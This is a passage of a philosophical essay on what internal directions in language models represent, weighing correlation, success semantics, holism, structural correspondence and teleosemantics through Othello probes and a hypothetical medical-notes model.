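The original probes were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that such a probe might be computing the board state itself. Linear probes, which can compute much less on their own, had reached only 76–79% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues answered the objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black",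 "white" and "empty". They could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors along the probes' directions.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result against a stricter baseline, the accuracy possible from tracking where discs were placed but ignoring flips. A linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this baseline. A linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap left by ignoring flips.

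This contrast favours the role account. If an activation also records whose turn it is, it carries the same information whether pieces are labelled "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", because each labelling can be converted into the other. The labellings differ in how well they suit what the later layers have to compute. The network has to apply the rule for a legal move for each player in turn, and that rule is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and yours. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process in two steps, in which the network updates its board and then uses it to work out which moves are legal.

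*Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the network has acquired a representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction, but objects to treating this as proof that language models understand the world. The Othello evidence is also limited because the list of moves completely determines the board, so neither a state's correlations nor its effects can show whether it stands for the board or for a complicated fact about the list. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules so that the same moves can lead to different boards, but the rules and the moves together still determine the board, whereas a medical note does not determine whether the patient has recovered. The Othello experiments strongly support the claim that a network can build and use a hidden variable, but they provide no evidence about whether its states can represent the world, rather than just the text, when the two differ.

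### Success as the standard

Nothing so far explains why the 50 cheerful notes should count as errors. They turn the direction on and raise the probability of "discharged", just as notes about recovered patients do, so this effect is part of the direction's actual role. Block acknowledges the general problem. Someone who answers "5" to "57 + 65" may have made a mistake in addition, or may use "+" to mean a different operation, for which 5 is the right answer. A list of what the person does fits both descriptions.

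In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested a standard for content, using the example of a chicken's behaviour towards caterpillars (quoted in Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*). The behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so we might call it a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory, now known as success semantics. In his version, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes will satisfy the desires behind them.

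We can apply the idea to a network by replacing actions with predictions and satisfied desires with accuracy. A state's content is then the condition under which the predictions it causes are correct. In the medical notes example, the model predicts "discharged" when the direction is on and the opposite when it is off. The first prediction is correct exactly when the patient has recovered, and the second exactly when the patient has not. So the direction stands for recovery, and its errors are the 50 cheerful notes, which are false alarms, and the 50 recovered patients it misses.

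We can quantify this by imagining that we correct every readout that would be mistaken under a proposed content. A patient for whom the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the total loss, while one for whom that probability is 0.1 adds about 2.30.

| Proposed content | Swaps that match | Mistaken readouts | Average loss after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|
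| Wording of the kind that turns the direction on | 100% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Recovered, or has a cheerful note | 95% | 50 | 0.22 |
| Recovered | 90% | 100 | 0.11 |

The three descriptions now rank in the reverse of their order under correlation. The one that fits the direction worst gives the best predictions once the readout is corrected to match it, while the one that fits perfectly can't improve predictions because it leaves nothing to correct.

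Whyte's demand for a guarantee is too strong. Simon Blackburn objected that acting on a true belief can still fail because some of the agent's other beliefs are false. Whyte's defenders can reply that each belief combines with different beliefs to produce many actions, so we can work out all the contents together, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. But even someone with only true beliefs about where the cookies are may find the cupboard locked. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay replied that people often act without any such belief, and that if we define it as whatever else success requires, the theory becomes true by definition.

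Nanay applies the idea only to the simple states that directly guide an action, and holds that these states are more likely to guide it well when they are correct. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that revised versions of the theory, including Nanay's, do not solve its problems. For a network, using the average loss in the table already replaces guaranteed success with a tendency to succeed. But an average depends on which patients we include, which was also a difficulty for correlation.

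Yetman makes a different objection, that the map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if somebody holds it the wrong way round and gets lost every time. By analogy, suppose that the later layers of the medical model worked in reverse, so that turning the direction on made "discharged" less likely. Those predictions would be right when the patient had not recovered, so success semantics would reverse the direction's content. Such a reversal is hard to accept for a map, whose many streets match the city's, but less absurd for a single on-or-off state, which has no structure of its own to show which way round it should go.

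This account also depends on what counts as success. If success means predicting the text correctly, adding a concept loss doesn't change the standard. If it means a low value of whatever loss the developer chose, then under a concept loss that rewards low harm readouts, a low readout would help on every text, harmful or not, so it wouldn't stand for any particular condition.

### Recovery, or the word "discharged"

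The next line in the medical notes is "discharged" exactly when the patient has recovered. A readout that matched the next line would therefore also bring the average loss down to 0.11, and the next line is closer to what the model is predicting. The two would differ if 40 of the recovered patients moved to another clinic and their files read "transferred". If the readout matched recovery perfectly, the model would wrongly expect "discharged" for those 40, and its average loss at predicting whether that word comes next would be about 0.19. If the readout matched the next line, the loss would still be 0.11. Judged by accuracy alone, the direction should represent the next line rather than recovery.

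Someone who thinks the state represents recovery can object that this explanation is empty. Saying that a prediction of "discharged" succeeds when the next line is "discharged" amounts to saying that it succeeds when it succeeds. Nanay makes a similar complaint about beliefs that nothing will get in the way. Recovery, they can say, explains the success because it affects both how the note is worded and, later, what the next line says, which is why a state computed from the note can help predict the line at all.

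The defender can also look for other predictions that depend on the same direction. If it also helps to predict "stop antibiotics", "follow-up in six weeks" and "wife notified", each prediction has its own condition in the text, but recovery accounts for all of them and is a more economical explanation than a list of phrases. This is the simultaneous-equations reply again, and it is unavailable in the original example, where the direction affects only one prediction. Even with many predictions, somebody could propose that the direction means "the file is of the kind that recovered patients have", which is still a fact about text. Yetman, whose conditions for representation also rely on a state's role, leaves open whether language models represent text or the world.

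### The carousel

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that no account based on relations among internal states could settle what a representation means. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only get from one unknown symbol to another. A language model replaces the symbols with vectors, and they describe it as stuck on a "carousel of numbers". Relations among representations may be enough for "and" or "if", whose meaning arguably consists in the inferences they allow, but they can't connect a representation to something in the world, such as a coconut or a patient.

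In Othello, for example, turning the board through 180 degrees swaps the squares D3 and E6 but leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. If a network's internal states mirrored the game perfectly, the state for D3 would have the same relations to all the others as the state for E6 has after the turn. Those relations therefore can't determine which square either state stands for. The input determines this, because the word "D3" affects one state and "E6" affects the other. So even here, a state's role has to include at least its connections to the input text.

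A short-armed role stops at the network's inputs and outputs. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that such a role can still provide a weak kind of reference. Models of different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if a model had learned only how words relate within its own language. But the alignment matches one representation with another, which is why Søgaard calls the reference weak, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that linking the two connects neither to the world.

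Harman's long-armed roles avoid the problem by including the world. The role of the recovery direction then includes the fact that recovered patients cause doctors to write the notes that turn it on. Block instead proposes two factors, an internal role that stops at the skin and a separate relation to the world that determines what the state refers to. He uses this theory to answer Fodor, who had objected that instructions for finding the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" in a library would lead only to more words, never to Napoleon. On the two-factor theory, the internal role doesn't need to reach Napoleon, because the separate relation to the world determines reference. Block also suspects that his theory and Harman's differ only verbally, because splitting a long-armed role at the skin gives a short-armed role and something that looks like an ordinary theory of reference.

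Either way, the part of content that depends on things outside the model still needs a theory. If correlation fixes what the direction refers to, then it again refers to the wording of the notes and can't be in error. If the direction refers to the condition under which its predictions succeed, it can refer to recovery, but only if we have some reason to choose recovery over the next line of the note. Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what keeps the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "water is greenish" while being true only if 3 is prime. Block replies that nothing in the theory rules out such a sentence, and that anyone who accepts both inferential roles and truth conditions faces the same question. So a complete description of what the direction does inside the model, however carefully tested, leaves open whether the direction misrepresents the patient's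 condition when a note is misleadingly cheerful.

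## How much of a role can change before the content changes

A training step adjusts nearly every weight in a network, so it slightly alters what activates a direction and how the direction affects the model's predictions. If a direction's role fixes its content, then either the content changes at every step or only some changes in role affect the content. Fodor and Lepore argued that nobody who holds a role account can say which changes those are.

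### The argument from holism

In this debate, holism is the view that all of a state's relations contribute to its meaning. Fodor and Lepore argued in a 1992 book, *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*, that role accounts lead to holism and that the consequences are absurd. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, restates their reasoning, which we can set out in four steps:

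1. A state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, such as the inferences it takes part in.
2. Some relations must count, because otherwise a great many states would share the same empty meaning.
3. No principled line divides the relations that count from the rest, so all of them count.
4. Any two people differ in some of these relations, and so does one person at two different times. So they never mean the same thing.

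In Block's example, one person infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and another doesn't. If every inference counts toward meaning, they mean different things by at least one of the words "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". When one asserts that rattling snakes are dangerous and the other denies it, they aren't disagreeing about the same claim. Nobody can change their mind about it either, because the sentence they reject no longer means what it did when they accepted it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, add that translation would be impossible.

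The versions of a model that a developer saves during training are like one person at different times. If the argument is sound, a harm direction would change its meaning after one training step, so a developer could never find that it had kept its meaning through training or that it had begun to misrepresent harm.

The claim that no principled line exists comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. One natural line separates inferences that hold because of what words mean from inferences that depend on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates this with "Pediatricians are doctors", which is analytic (true because of its meaning), and "Pediatricians are rich", which is synthetic (its truth also depends on how pediatricians fare). Quine attacked this distinction in 1951. Fodor and Lepore suspect that he was right, but Boghossian,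 in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, stresses that they conclude only that conceptual-role semantics is false if Quine is right.

The last step of the argument is also open to doubt. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman, 1999) separates the claim that a state's meaning depends on all of its relations from the claim that the meaning changes whenever any of those relations does. An election result depends on every vote, but it usually stays the same when one voter switches sides.

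Success semantics, on which a state's content is the condition under which the predictions it causes are correct, can give this kind of stability. Suppose further training weakens the direction in the medical notes, so that the probability of "discharged" falls from 0.9 to 0.85 when the direction is on and rises from 0.1 to 0.15 when it is off. We can again correct every readout that would be mistaken under each proposed content. The average loss is now 0.34 for "wording of the kind that turns the direction on", 0.25 for "recovered, or has a cheerful note" and 0.16 for "recovered". All three losses are slightly higher than before, but "recovered" still gives the best predictions. This would remain true until both probabilities reached 0.5, when the direction would no longer affect the prediction. However, the stability comes from the standard of success, which a list of the direction's causes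 and effects doesn't supply.

### A privileged core

Another reply is that only core relations fix meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* calls this view molecularism and says it seems to need some version of the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine attacked. Philosophers have become more hopeful about finding a workable version.

Block thinks that even if the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, it would leave too few relations in the core that fixes meaning. "Cats are grown-up kittens" and "Dogs are grown-up puppies" may both be analytic, but they have the same form, so they can't explain how "cat" differs in meaning from "dog". The inference from "dog" to "barks" would help, but it isn't analytic.

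Fodor and Lepore argue separately that the core would have to be analytic. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined, which is why people can understand phrases they have never met. Roles don't obviously combine in this way. Suppose hardly any cows and hardly any brown things are dangerous, but nearly all of the few brown cows are. Anyone who knows this will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", although neither word supports the inference by itself. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" does follow from the words alone, and it is analytic.

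Block replies that the role of "snake" can include the inference to "dangerous if rattling", and the role of "cow" could likewise include "dangerous if brown". The roles of the words would then determine the role of the phrase. But this works only if a word's role includes everything the speaker believes about the things it names, so it leads back to holism.

A researcher can measure how strongly a direction in a network affects each later component and treat the largest effects as the core of its role. But this requires choosing a cut-off, since effects come in all sizes, and the largest effects may not be the important ones. For example, a direction that represents harm might affect the tone of every reply but only occasionally determine whether the model refuses a request.

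### Similarity instead of sameness

Block defends the view that every inference a term figures in contributes to its meaning. On this holist view, exact sameness of meaning will be rare, but Block (1998), in *Holism*, mentions that holists can replace it with degrees of similarity. Two people who disagree only about rattling snakes would then mean nearly the same thing by "snake", and a direction in activation space would keep nearly all its meaning from one training step to the next.

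Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that similarity can't replace sameness. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. They add that things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter a great deal. For example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without.

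Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 harmful texts are fiction. The contents "harmful" and "harmful and not fiction" then agree about 98% of harmful texts and all harmless ones. For many purposes the difference is negligible. But if a new loss rewards low readouts for harm, training could push the model towards harmful fiction, the 2% where the two contents disagree, and the difference would then matter most. Graded similarity can still be useful, but we learn little from a similarity score until somebody specifies how the two contents are similar and why that similarity matters.

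### Comparing distances between activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space, and that they are similar when their positions are close. A space for faces might have twenty dimensions, one of them for the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore asked when two people, or two networks, have the same space. It seems the dimensions would have to stand for the same properties, which again raises the question of when two meanings are the same.

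Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that we can compare two networks' representations without knowing what the dimensions stand for. We give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose a network with two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) gives red the activation (0, 0), orange (0, 1) and blue (3, 1). A network with three hidden units gives them (5, 5, 5), (5, 5, 7) and (5, 11, 7). The distances from red to orange, orange to blue and red to blue are 1, 3 and 3.16 in the first network, and 2, 6 and 6.32 in the second. Each distance in the second network is twice the matching distance in the first, so the correlation is 1, even though the activations have different numbers of entries.

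Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings gave the measured light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights. They then compared networks by correlating the 196,251 distances between pairs of samples in each network's hidden-unit activations. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the light. Networks that received only list numbers matched the others somewhat less well.

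Laakso and Cottrell also varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, using the decimal and list-number encodings. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. But it fell to about 0.3 between networks with different encodings, which they thought was probably due to shorter training.

The evidence is strong that networks of different sizes arrange the samples alike. It is weaker for networks with different "senses", because the three encodings of light in the first experiment already resembled one another before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

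Fodor and Lepore replied that this is the wrong comparison, because a dimension of activation space corresponds to a neuron, while a dimension of a space of meanings corresponds to a property such as hardness. They saw no argument that similar patterns of activation must have similar contents. If two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are alive, it is doubtful that they have similar concepts of rock. Laakso and Cottrell could answer that this extra belief would change the distances by placing rocks nearer to animals.

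Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern of activity in a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep the connections among them, the pattern may do something else, or nothing, depending on what other neurons they connect to. Similarly, retraining could change only the layers after a given layer. The distances between activations at that layer would have a correlation of 1 with the distances before retraining, because none of them would have changed, but the direction's effects on predictions might be completely different.

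The measure can also stay the same when a readout stops working. Suppose the activation h is (5, 0) for every harmful text and (0, 0) for every harmless one, so the readout w = (1, 0) separates them. If retraining rotates the space by 90 degrees, harmful texts get the activation (0, 5) and w·h is zero for every text, but the distances between activations are unchanged. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn of a related problem with representational similarity analysis, a widely used method that also compares patterns of similarity. When two systems' patterns match, researchers can draw incorrect conclusions about the mechanisms inside them.

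### Newman's objection

Some philosophers give structure a larger role. On their structural-correspondence accounts, a set of internal states represents a set of things at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, as on a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. The geometry of colour that Piantadosi and Hill cite is a similar correspondence in a language model. In some models, activations for historical events also lie in date order along certain directions.

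In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any structure fits any collection with the right number of things, if we are free to choose the mapping and the relations. Suppose the readout along a direction can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. We can pair these readouts with any four planets, and say that one planet "precedes" another if we paired it with a lower readout. The order of the readouts then perfectly mirrors the relation "precedes" among the planets.

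Excluding relations we made up doesn't solve the problem. Of the 24 ways to pair four readouts with four planets, one puts the planets in order of size and another puts them in order of distance from the sun (unless the two orders are the same). Without some restriction on the mapping, the direction represents both size and distance, along with anything else that comes in an order.

### Unrestricted maps in neural networks

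Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result about causal abstraction, the method that tests whether a network carries out an algorithm by swapping values between inputs. To make a swap, a researcher has to decide where in the activation the algorithm's variable is. In the medical notes, it was the readout w·h. More generally, the researcher can apply an invertible function φ to the activations of two inputs, A and B, and compute

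h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_A), with some entries replaced by those of φ(h_B))

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, in the sense that matching swaps have matching effects. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can
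- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables

The second condition means that each activation identifies its input. φ can therefore work roughly like an enormous lookup table, which finds an activation that will make the later layers give the output the algorithm requires. φ then carries out the algorithm in place of the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a φ from limited data.

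In practice, Sutter and colleagues could often match an algorithm to a network that had not learned the task. In one task's example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. They tested four language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest had learned the task. When φ was a small neural network, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly in all four sizes of model, even with random weights. With a linear φ, the match in the largest model improved along with its performance on the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

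Flexible maps didn't always succeed. On a simpler task, in which a network compares two pairs of inputs, one of the three proposed algorithms matched only about half the time with every kind of map tested. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of the map φ.

The dilemma in the title is that a linear map may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find nearly anything. When a harm readout stops working after retraining, a developer may search for harm elsewhere in the activations, find it, and conclude that the vehicle has moved. But a sufficiently flexible search could support the same conclusion about a model with random weights, so the strength of the developer's conclusion depends on how restricted the search was.

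### Structure that the system exploits

Williams, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, proposes that a structural correspondence can give states content only if the system exploits it. This requires that later processing be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well that relation matches the thing represented. Slight differences in the colour of neurons might mirror something in an animal's surroundings, but this correspondence fails the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this fails the second condition because the match wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

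Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as possible evidence of such sensitivity. They found that when a language model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries tended to produce their capitals, such as "Beijing" for China, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the model responds to a consistent relation between its activations for countries and for capitals.

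According to Mallory, a relation between activations, such as a pattern of distances, could represent something in one network and nothing in another, depending on the architecture. In a modern language model, attention heads compare the activations for different words by computing dot products (the same kind of sum as w·h), so relations between activations can affect later processing. An older recurrent network compresses the text into a single hidden vector and has no operation for making such comparisons.

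The exploitation requirement excludes the planets, because their sizes don't help explain the medical model's predictions. It also excludes the random language models, which can't do the task and so have no success to explain. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem is about networks that do succeed, and swaps made with a flexible φ change these networks' outputs just as the algorithm predicts. To exclude these cases, we have to require that the network respond to the variable in its ordinary operation, without φ to pick out the right activation. Harding's rule that a probe must be a plausible stand-in for the later layers is one such restriction.

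Even when a network exploits some structure, we may not know which one. The way people use colour words partly mirrors the colours, so a language model might succeed by tracking how the words are used and match the colours only as a side effect. Whether the match with word use or the match with colours explains its success depends on what counts as success. Shea judges that by the outcomes that learning or natural selection stabilised.

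### Measuring sameness after retraining

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They propose judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Similarly, we can decide whether a representation still has the same role by first choosing which of its consumers and which interventions matter for our purpose.

Suppose the direction in the medical notes also affects three other predictions, and a hospital retrains the model. The table shows how much switching the direction from off to on raises the probability of each line at the point in a file where it might appear.

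| Predicted line | Effect before retraining | Effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| "Discharged" | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| "Stop antibiotics" | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| "Follow-up in six weeks" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Wife notified" | 0.20 | 0.00 |

One simple measure is the total change as a share of the total original effect. Here that is 0.26 out of 1.80, so about 86% of the role remains. If we count only the first three lines, the figure is 96%, and if we count only the last, it is zero. None of these is the single correct figure. A hospital that uses the model to plan how many beds it needs can treat the direction as nearly unchanged, but a researcher studying how the model keeps track of patients' families can't.

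The result also depends on the intervention. Setting the direction halfway between on and off might reveal a change that turning it fully on does not, and steering far beyond its usual range would test activations that may never occur in practice. The researcher also has to say whether w stays fixed, because keeping it fixed tests the old vehicle, while fitting a new linear direction allows the vehicle to move.

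A role also includes what turns the state on. Suppose retraining leaves all four effects as they were, but the 50 cheerful notes about unrecovered patients no longer turn the direction on. The direction's role is then 100% the same measured by its effects, and 95% the same measured by which of the 1,000 patients turn it on. People can agree on both percentages and still disagree about whether the content changed. Someone who thinks the direction stands for recovery will say that it now makes 50 fewer errors. Someone who thinks it stood for "recovered, or has a cheerful note" will say either that it makes 50 new errors or that its content has changed.

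## Content as what training selected a state to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts only because the pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Philosophers of biology therefore call pumping the heart's function and the noise a side effect. On the history account, or teleosemantics, what a state represents likewise depends on what selection or learning kept it for, so two states with the same correlations and effects today could still differ in content.

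### Functions that a part can fail to perform

According to the view that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as dominant, a trait's function is the effect that historically explains why the trait persists. A damaged part keeps its function because the function depends on the past. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of a person's pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin when internal damage prevents it from secreting any. We couldn't identify this function from what the gland can do now, and for the same reason we can't tell from a state's present effects alone that one of them is a mistake.

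Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in the scene. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, natural selection favoured these neurons because their firing depended on edges, so they have the function of detecting edges. A neuron that fires without an edge fails to perform that function and so misrepresents the scene.

The account allows errors to be frequent. Suppose an animal's predator detector goes off ten times, once for a predator and nine times for a shadow. Fleeing from a shadow uses a little energy, while ignoring a predator can get the animal killed, so selection may favour this detector over a less sensitive one. The detector still represents predators, although nine in ten of its alarms are false.

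This account also specifies which cases determine a state's content, a question that the accounts based on correlation and success had trouble answering. The relevant cases are the ones that explain why the model has the state, which for the model that reads medical notes are its training notes. If a hospital where every unrecovered patient has a cheerful note starts using the model, the direction keeps the content it got from training but is wrong more often.

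### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Around a pond such things are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. Teleosemanticists agree that frogs have the internal signal behind this behaviour because it helped feed their ancestors. They disagree about what the signal represents, and therefore about whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet.

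In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, the content of the frog's signal depends on the mechanism that uses it. Every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, in this case from the frog's visual system to the mechanism that launches its tongue. The consumer's function is to get food. To find the signal's content, we look at past occasions when the consumer succeeded and ask what the signal had to match for the success to come about as it did. It had to match the presence of food, so the signal means something like "frog food here, now" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

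In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses help against leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive.

Millikan's theory is close to success semantics, but it counts only the past successes that explain why the consumer exists. Food only had to be there often enough for frogs to benefit, so the theory does not require, as Whyte's does, that a true belief guarantee success.

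Karen Neander thought that what the producer responds to fixes the content of perceptual states. The frog's visual system responds to how a thing looks, not to its nutritional value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, so on Neander's theory the signal means "something small, dark and moving". The pellet is all of these things, so the frog has represented it correctly. Errors still happen, but they are unusual. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

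Neander also had to explain why the signal doesn't stand for a pattern of light on the retina. Her answer is that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around. In a causal chain like this, the signal's content is the more distant cause.

Both theories have awkward consequences. Eating a fly wouldn't have helped an ancestral frog if the fly carried an infection or a crow was waiting nearby, so critics have said that on Millikan's theory the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries such detailed information, so the visual system can't have the function of producing states that match those conditions. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the signal's producer as well as its consumer.

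The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a harder case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, and climb a hill each morning to see something red. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the area is free of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation would walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning, and distinguishes what causes a state from what it represents. On Neander's theory, the state means "red".

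### Errors in the medical notes

The history account makes progress with the disjunction problem because it distinguishes responses that helped from those that did harm. Relative to a model that always gives "discharged" a probability of 0.5, the medical model's loss is about 0.59 lower each time the direction is on for a recovered patient, and about 1.61 higher each time it is on for an unrecovered patient with a cheerful note. Over the training notes, the 450 recovered patients lower the total loss by about 265, and the 50 others raise it by about 80. Training gave the direction its influence because of the 450 recovered patients, despite the other 50. So "recovered, or has a cheerful note" is a poor description of what the direction is for, even though it fits the direction's behaviour better than "recovered" does.

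It is less clear whether the direction represents recovery or the next line of the file. Its consumer is the later layers, whose job was to predict that line. When the direction was active and they predicted correctly, the next line was "discharged", just as food was present when the tongue succeeded. So Millikan's test seems to favour the next line, unless a full explanation of the layers' success has to mention the recovery that connects the note with the line.

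Neander's test gives a different result, because the next line comes later and can't have caused the direction to turn on. Recovery can have caused it, since recovery led a doctor to choose certain words, and those words turned the direction on. If a doctor's writing can be a link in the causal chain as reflected light is, then the direction responded to recovery by responding to the words, and it stands for recovery. This wouldn't work for every clue. Suppose the direction responded to a patient's youth, because young patients recover more often. Recovery doesn't make anyone young, so on Neander's theory the direction would mean "young", and it would not be an error for it to turn on for young patients who had not recovered.

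Neander offered this theory only for perception. Millikan pointed out that tomorrow never causes a thought about tomorrow, and much of a language model's processing concerns text that comes later.

### Functions from learning

Natural selection gave the frog its detector, but a language model's directions come from training, so the account needs functions that come from learning. A few years after setting out the correlational account, Dretske moved to such a view, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

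Dretske used certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets to illustrate a difficulty in saying what a state's function is. The pull of magnetic north leads the bacteria down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive, but a bar magnet held above them leads them up into water where they die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, and we could equally give them either function. Dretske suggested in 1986 that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing could clearly represent it, because there would then be no fixed list of nearer signs for the state to stand for instead. Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem.

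In a 1988 book, Dretske described how learning could recruit an internal state. The state already indicates something, and learning connects it to a particular behaviour because it indicates that thing. What the state indicated during learning helps explain why it now causes that behaviour.

We can follow the same process in a network with a single adjustable weight. Let s be 1 when the medical direction is on and −1 when it is off, and suppose the model gives "discharged" the probability

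P("discharged") = 1 / (1 + e^(−as))

where a is the weight that connects the direction to the prediction. At a = 0, the direction has no influence and the probability is always 0.5. The direction matches the next line for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so the slope of the average loss as a changes is

slope = 0.1 / (1 + e^(−a)) − 0.9 / (1 + e^a)

At a = 0 the slope is 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.40, so raising a lowers the loss, and training raises a. The slope reaches zero at a ≈ 2.2, where the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the original example. If the direction had matched the next line for only 500 patients, the slope at a = 0 would have been zero, and training would not have given the direction any influence. So the direction affects the prediction because of what it indicated, as Dretske required.

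Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory suits networks better than the frog theories do, because it doesn't require a clean division into producer and consumer. A language model lacks that division, since nearly every layer uses what earlier layers produced and adds something for later ones. Shea starts from the outcomes the whole system produces. An outcome can give the system's states content if the system produces it robustly, in response to varied inputs and in varied conditions, and if natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised it. Shea calls producing such an outcome a task function. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light just about meets the robustness requirement, but one that responds only to temperature doesn't.

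The content of an internal state then depends on which of its relations to the world helped the system produce the outcome. In the medical model, training has stabilised the outcome of predicting correctly from notes with many different wordings. Some critics think that too many systems meet Shea's requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory is similar enough to Millikan's that it may share its problem with overly specific contents.

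### Whether gradient descent selects

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeats this calculation for every weight in a network and moves each weight a small step down its slope.

The training algorithm calculates an improvement to a single network and makes it, which doesn't look much like natural selection. There is no population in which some networks have a feature and others lack it, and nothing dies or fails to reproduce. If a function requires that variants with some effect outlasted variants without it, then the states of a network trained this way have no functions, and so have no content according to teleosemantics.

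Most teleosemanticists have never required this much. Dretske appealed to conditioning, which changes a single animal, and Shea allows learning from feedback. Justin Garson has argued that keeping some things and losing others can be selection even if nothing is copied, so it would count as selection when a brain strengthens some connections at the expense of others. A neural network starts with many weak, random connections, and training strengthens some and weakens others. The comparison is imperfect because gradient descent often reshapes a connection into something new, whereas Garson's kind of selection would keep it or lose it.

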